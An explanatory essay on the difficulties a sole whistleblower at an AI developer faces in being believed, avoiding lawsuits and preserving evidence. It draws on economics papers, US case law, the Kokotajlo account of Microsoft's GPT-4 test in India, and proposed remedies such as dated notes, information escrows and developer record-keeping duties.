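*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2018) examines whether more potential witnesses are always better for offences such as workplace bullying, where conclusive evidence is rare, and how the number of potential reports affects what each one reveals. The calculation above assumed that every account multiplies the odds by five. But people decide whether to accuse someone partly by guessing what others will do. Both truthful witnesses and people with a grudge feel safer if they expect others to join in. Nadia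 has no one to join her, so a false accusation would be as risky for her as a true one. That is some reason to give her account more weight than one account among many. If she were ten times as likely to make the accusation if it were true than if it were false, her account alone would raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to 81%.

### The price of a document

Suppose Nadia kept a copy of a message confirming the cancellation, and that such a message is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. That message alone would raise the outsider's confidence in the claim from 30% to 90%, nearly as much as two independent witnesses would.

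The message also gives the company something to sue over. Say that defending a lawsuit costs the former employee $300,000, that she would owe another $500,000 if she lost, and that she would lose 30% of the time. The average cost of being sued is then $450,000. If the chance of a lawsuit is 5% when she only talks and 20% when she also has the message, her expected cost rises from $22,500 to $90,000, so being believed costs her an extra $67,500 on average. The worst case is much more expensive, since losing a lawsuit would cost her $800,000.

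With eleven colleagues who remember the meeting, she could leave the message on the company's computer and let them confirm her account.

### What silence loses

The last of these harms mostly affects other people. If each of twelve witnesses has a 20% chance of ever speaking, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, compared with 20% when there is only one witness.

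Real witnesses don't decide independently, and the insiders in Choo and colleagues' game spoke far more often when nobody else could. But only about 60% of those lone insiders spoke, so even if Nadia were as willing as they were, the fact would still be lost about 40% of the time.

The longer a former employee waits to disclose, the more likely the record is to be lost or become useless. If the chance of that is 10% each year, the record has a 59% chance of lasting five years. In most famous whistleblowing cases, continuing wrongdoing kept producing new evidence. Beri and Baker found that the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of their 30 cases, and that where it had a known end date it typically lasted about three years. Each new forged invoice gives someone another chance to notice, but a company cancels a particular test only once. If it cancels tests at several launches, later witnesses can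 make up for a missing early one, at least as evidence of a habit.

Between 20% and 33% of the people in those cases had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. This may matter for skipped tests, because the person with the best record of a cancellation could well be the one who carried it out, which would give her another reason to say nothing.

### Whether stronger evidence makes people speak

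Experiments don't entirely support the conclusion from these sums that a sole witness should be the least willing to come forward. *Reporting Fraud* (Brink, Eller and Gan, 2015) studied whether managers would report a fraud, varying how strong the evidence was and whether other employees also knew. When the evidence was strong, managers who alone knew of the fraud felt more personally responsible and were more likely to report it than managers who shared the knowledge. When the evidence was weak, it made no difference whether anyone else knew.

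The managers had far less than $2 million at stake, but the result suggests that the kind of record a sole witness has matters a lot. A tester with a copy of the cancellation message may feel that it is up to her to speak. A tester with only a memory is just as alone, but she may doubt that her evidence is enough, and nothing in the experiment suggests that being the only witness would then push her to speak. If so, having a document makes a former employee more likely to speak as well as more likely to be believed.

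A related experiment studied company rewards for reporting fraud internally. Participants were more likely to say they would report inside the company than to the SEC, regardless of the reward or the strength of the evidence. They were most willing to report to the SEC when the evidence was strong and the company offered an internal reward. When the evidence was weak, the reward made them less willing to do so. A developer that paid for internal reports might therefore receive more reports from people with weak evidence, while regulators received fewer. That would be fine if the developer investigated properly, but the developer would also control the only evidence.

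### Inquiries that don't give the source away

A regulator can reduce the first problem, being the only suspect, by acting less predictably. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows how, using a formal model with three players: an *agent* who may misbehave (in Nadia's case, the company), a *monitor* who sees what the agent did (Nadia), and a *principal* who can step in (a regulator). The monitor sends the principal a message that the principal can't verify. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

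Suppose the regulator opens an inquiry after every report and never opens one otherwise. An inquiry then proves that Nadia spoke. The company has to carry out its threat only if she speaks, which makes the threat both easy to maintain and effective. She stays silent, so a regulator that ties its inquiries too closely to reports stops receiving them.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the regulator has to weaken the link between reports and inquiries. Suppose the sole witness reports in 50 of 100 cases like Nadia's. The regulator opens an inquiry in all 50 of those cases and in 25 of the 50 cases where the witness stays silent. Of the 75 inquiries, 50 follow a report, so a company facing an inquiry can be only 67% sure that its former employee spoke.

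This also changes what Nadia risks by speaking. Suppose the company takes $1 million from her whenever there is an inquiry. Under the predictable policy, reporting raises the chance of an inquiry from zero to certainty and costs her $1 million. Under the blurred policy, she already faces an expected loss of $500,000 if she stays silent, so reporting adds only $500,000. This protection is unpleasant because part of it comes from making silence dangerous. The hope is that the company drops the threat, since a third of the time it would be punishing someone who had stayed silent as it wanted.

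The regulator pays for 25 extra inquiries in every 100 cases. If each inquiry cost $200,000, an invented figure, the extra ones would cost $5 million, and companies that did nothing wrong would also lose time. Some of the money isn't wasted, because some silent witnesses had something to report.

The regulator could reduce the number of inquiries from 75 to 60 by opening them after 80% of reports and in 40% of cases without one. The company would still infer a 67% chance that the former employee had reported, because an inquiry would still be twice as likely after a report. But ten people who took the risk of reporting would see nothing happen, and word of that could put others off. If the regulator audited everyone instead, an audit would reveal nothing about who had spoken, but this would require 100 inquiries.

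The model also implies that the number of reports can mislead. If reports double after a regulator starts random inquiries, the reason may be that witnesses are less afraid, even if misconduct has not increased. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a regulator can still judge its policy from unverifiable reports if the design accounts for how the policy changes what people report.

Using random inquiries to protect a source is awkward with AI developers. There are only a handful of them, so a regulator can't spread its inquiries across hundreds of cases. The regulator's questions can also reveal the source. If it asks why the company cancelled one biology test in April, and only Nadia knew about it, random inquiries elsewhere won't hide that she was the source. The regulator would have to ask every developer for the full test records of several launches and find the April test among them.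 Journalists can't use the method at all, because they have nothing to publish about people who stayed silent.

### Keeping or copying company documents

American law gives departing employees no general right to keep copies of their employer's documents, and most contracts require them to return everything. An employee who takes files may be sued for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, even if she meant to expose wrongdoing. Katyal argues that secrecy already keeps much proprietary software beyond legal scrutiny.

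Courts sometimes excuse the copying. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court listed factors judges should weigh in a discrimination case, including how the employee got the documents, whom she gave them to, why she did so, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy. Someone who came across a message in her ordinary work and gave it only to her lawyer is in a much better position than someone who searched a colleague's files and posted the results.

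The most relevant decision for California is *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), from the federal appeals court that covers the state. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's data before she left, and later sued the company for defrauding the government. The court upheld the company's contract claim against her. It left open whether the law should ever excuse a whistleblower who takes confidential documents, but said the whistleblower would at least have to show why she needed those particular ones. Under that reasoning, Nadia could probably defend keeping one message more easily than keeping a folder of biological test results "just in case". But a person who doesn't yet know what the company will deny has good reason to want the whole folder.

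#### Immunity for confidential reports

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also lets them include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it would protect outside testers, whom most retaliation laws leave out.

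It has four gaps that matter for a sole witness:

- It covers only suspected violations of law, so a broken promise counts only where a law such as SB 53 makes it one.
- It does not cover journalists or the public.
- It blocks trade-secret claims but doesn't mention claims for breach of a confidentiality agreement.
- It does not excuse breaking into files that the person had no right to open.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity and asked the judge to dismiss the case. The judge refused, because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. An employee in his position may have to pay for months of litigation to prove he was in the right.

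### When the messages no longer exist

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence, such as messages, in federal civil cases. A party must preserve this evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. If the party fails to take reasonable steps to do so and nobody can recover the messages elsewhere, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the messages were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only if there is proof that it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

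The timing of a deletion is usually decisive. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the defendants moved to Signal and turned on automatic deletion right after learning that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating them. The judge allowed an inference that the lost messages would have hurt their case. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco also sanctioned Google for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically during a lawsuit over its app store.

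Someone whose chats disappeared before a dispute was foreseeable would normally face no such penalty. An employer can still hold the disappearance against them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI did so when it dismissed Balesni and Korbak.

People who fear their boss often use disappearing messages to protect themselves, which also destroys their evidence. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi recounts that Ilya Sutskever collected seventy pages of Slack messages for OpenAI's board in 2023 to show why Sam Altman and Greg Brockman should not run the company. He sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

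The duty to preserve evidence also applies to companies, so a sole witness can have records preserved without taking them herself. Her lawyer can write to the company, describe the claim she expects to bring, and ask it to keep the test logs and messages from the relevant weeks. After such a letter, the company can't easily say that it deleted them by accident.

But this works only if the company has reason to expect a lawsuit. If it broke a voluntary promise and did nothing to Nadia, she may have no claim, and the company can keep deleting old messages on its normal schedule. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but only if an investigation is underway or expected. When OpenAI's critics were describing hurried tests, hardly any law would have stopped a developer from deleting its test logs.

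### The GPT-4 test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo's account of a test in India is the best real example of how outsiders treat a claim that only one named person will make. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In a 2023 statement, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's process in 2021 and applied it to GPT-4.

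Roose (2024) published Kokotajlo's account in The New York Times on the day of the Right to Warn letter. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard from others that Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval. He also said the board found out because Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

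#### Microsoft's two replies

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, initially denied it. He said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

After the article appeared, Shaw took this back. He wrote that further checks had shown that Bing did run "a small flight" (a trial release to a limited group of users) in which some of the results came from an early form of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

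Shaw's second statement confirms the central claim that Microsoft skipped a review its own process required, which makes this one of the few confirmed safety shortcuts in the public record. It leaves out how the board learned of the test and what it did next. The board's approval after the fact fits Kokotajlo's complaint that it rarely slowed anything down, but the board might also have examined the model properly and found it acceptable.

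#### What a reader could have known

Before the second statement, readers had good reasons to be sceptical. Kokotajlo had no document and was repeating what colleagues had told him, so his account deserved less weight than an eyewitness's. Using invented numbers again, if he was three times as likely to give this account if it was true than if it was false, a reader who had thought it 30% likely to be true would move to 56%. Shaw's denial was specific, which is riskier for a company than a vague one. If Microsoft was three times as likely to issue that denial if the account was false than if it was true, the reader would return to 30%.

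Platformer reacted in roughly this way. It compared the one specific complaint with Microsoft's denial and judged that the charges felt thin, which was reasonable at the time but wrong.

Some independent evidence had been public for more than a year. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post in February 2023. It could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what other users were then seeing from the new Bing. The post shows that something like the new Bing was running in India before its launch. It doesn't show which model the chatbot used or whether a safety board had approved it, which only the companies' records could show.

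Other people besides Kokotajlo knew about the test. The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, who had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". If Hilton knew about the test in June 2024 from his own work, the signatories included a second witness, but Roose's article names only Kokotajlo as a source for it. Readers had only Kokotajlo's account because the others hadn't spoken publicly.

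The former employee gave his name, and for a short time he was not believed. He had already put about $1.7 million of equity at risk, most of what he owned. He produced no documents, and Microsoft does not appear to have sued him. His claim was confirmed because Microsoft still had records and was willing to correct itself. If it had deleted them or not looked again, the claim would probably still be a rumour that the company had denied.

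The correction also spread less well than the denial. NZ Herald carries the first version of the article, in which Shaw disputes the claims, without the later admission. Madhyamam reports the admission but misdates it by almost two years, placing it after The New Yorker's investigation. No similar admission has settled Altman's later dispute with Mira Murati over whether another model needed the same kind of review.

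### Keeping the record alive

#### Dated notes

The simplest remedy is for employees to write down what happened on the same day, including who gave the order, who was present and which rule it broke. American courts can let a witness's notes be read to a jury if she made them while the matter was fresh and no longer remembers it well. The notes don't corroborate her account, because she wrote them, but they do counter the suspicion that she made it up after a quarrel or has misremembered it. If the notes made her account eight times as likely if true than if false, instead of five times, an outsider who initially gave her claim a 30% chance of being true would raise that to 77% instead of 68%.

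She can prove the date by computing a digital fingerprint of the file and sending it to someone else. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone can later use it to check that the file hasn't changed. Notes recording that management cancelled the fine-tuned biology test carry much less legal risk than notes that include its results. She shouldn't keep them on the company's laptop, which she will have to return.

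#### Deposit with a lawyer

A lawyer can store the notes, warn her about documents she shouldn't have, write to the company about preserving evidence, and pass a report to officials without giving her name. The trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about suspected law-breaking. Lawrence Lessig, who had also advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the Right to Warn group without charge from the start.

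The lawyer can't do much to keep the former employee from being identified, because hiding her name doesn't help if only she could have known what was disclosed. A lawyer must also normally follow the client's instructions, so if the former employee decides never to speak, her notes stay in the lawyer's safe.

#### An escrow that waits for a match

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a cleverer kind of deposit in *Information Escrows* (2012). A witness files a sealed report with a trusted organisation, which opens it only when somebody else files a report about the same thing, so nobody has to come forward first. The American non-profit Callisto has used this idea for reports of sexual assault, matching people who name the same perpetrator.

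A strict escrow releases a report of a skipped test only if a second witness also files one, so its usefulness depends on how many people know about the test. If each of twelve witnesses has a 20% chance of filing, the chance of at least two reports is 73%. With two witnesses it is 4%, and with one it is zero. A strict escrow therefore does nothing for a sole witness, and it might even do harm if she files, feels that she has done her duty, and waits for a match that can't come.

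Two changes to the escrow would help. It could match reports about the same kind of shortcut at the same developer. If six people were each the only witness to a different cancelled test, and each had a 20% chance of filing, there would be a 34% chance that at least two would file and be matched. The matched reports would be evidence of a habit, though not proof of any one event. The escrow could also open a report on a date the witness chose, perhaps after she had sold her shares.

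Any escrow would have to require people to say how they know what they report. If Kokotajlo and a colleague had both heard about India from the same person, their reports would have matched without adding any evidence. People may also be more willing to report a rumour when a lone report stays sealed and has no consequences for them.

#### Duties on developers to keep records

The remedies so far depend on the witness. The most effective remedy would be to require developers to keep the records themselves, so that fewer people become sole witnesses.

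The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the testing process and results, and to give it to regulators on request. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Lawmakers later rewrote much of that act.

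A duty to keep test results would not cover cancelled tests, which have no results, so the rule would have to include decisions as well. For every test the framework requires, the developer would record whether it ran, which version of the model it used, how long it took, and who cancelled or shortened it and why. A comparable rule requires American auditors to keep their papers for seven years, including those that conflict with their final conclusions.

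Such a log would reduce all four problems. Anyone with access could have been the source, a regulator could check the claim, Nadia would not need to copy anything, and the record would outlast her memory. The log would also protect a careful company against a false accusation. The main objection is that managers who know they are creating evidence may give orders without recording them. Even then, a blank entry beside a required test would look suspicious, which would give Nadia more evidence than she has now.

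| Remedy | Being the only suspect | Being believed | Being sued | Losing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated notes | No help | Some help | Low risk if they contain no secrets | Helps while she keeps them |
| Deposit with a lawyer | Little help | Helps prove the date | Immunity for some disclosures | Helps, but she controls the release |
| Matching escrow | Helps if others file | Strong help if the reports are independent | Little change | No help for a sole witness without a release date |
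| Duty to keep records | Helps if many people can see the log | Strong help | She needs no copies | Strong help |

#### Outside assessors inside the company

Outside assessors might find a sole witness before she leaves. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, describes agreements under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company. The protocols include a section on discussions with employees.

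*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, includes Apollo's account of the terms for a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The team may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential material, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

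Requiring confirmation before publication is a sensible check against gossip for most findings. But nobody can independently establish a claim when one person holds the only record of it. If an employee tells Apollo that she alone heard a manager cancel a test, the claim reaches the public only if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then learn that something was missing, and Apollo could still look for the relevant log.
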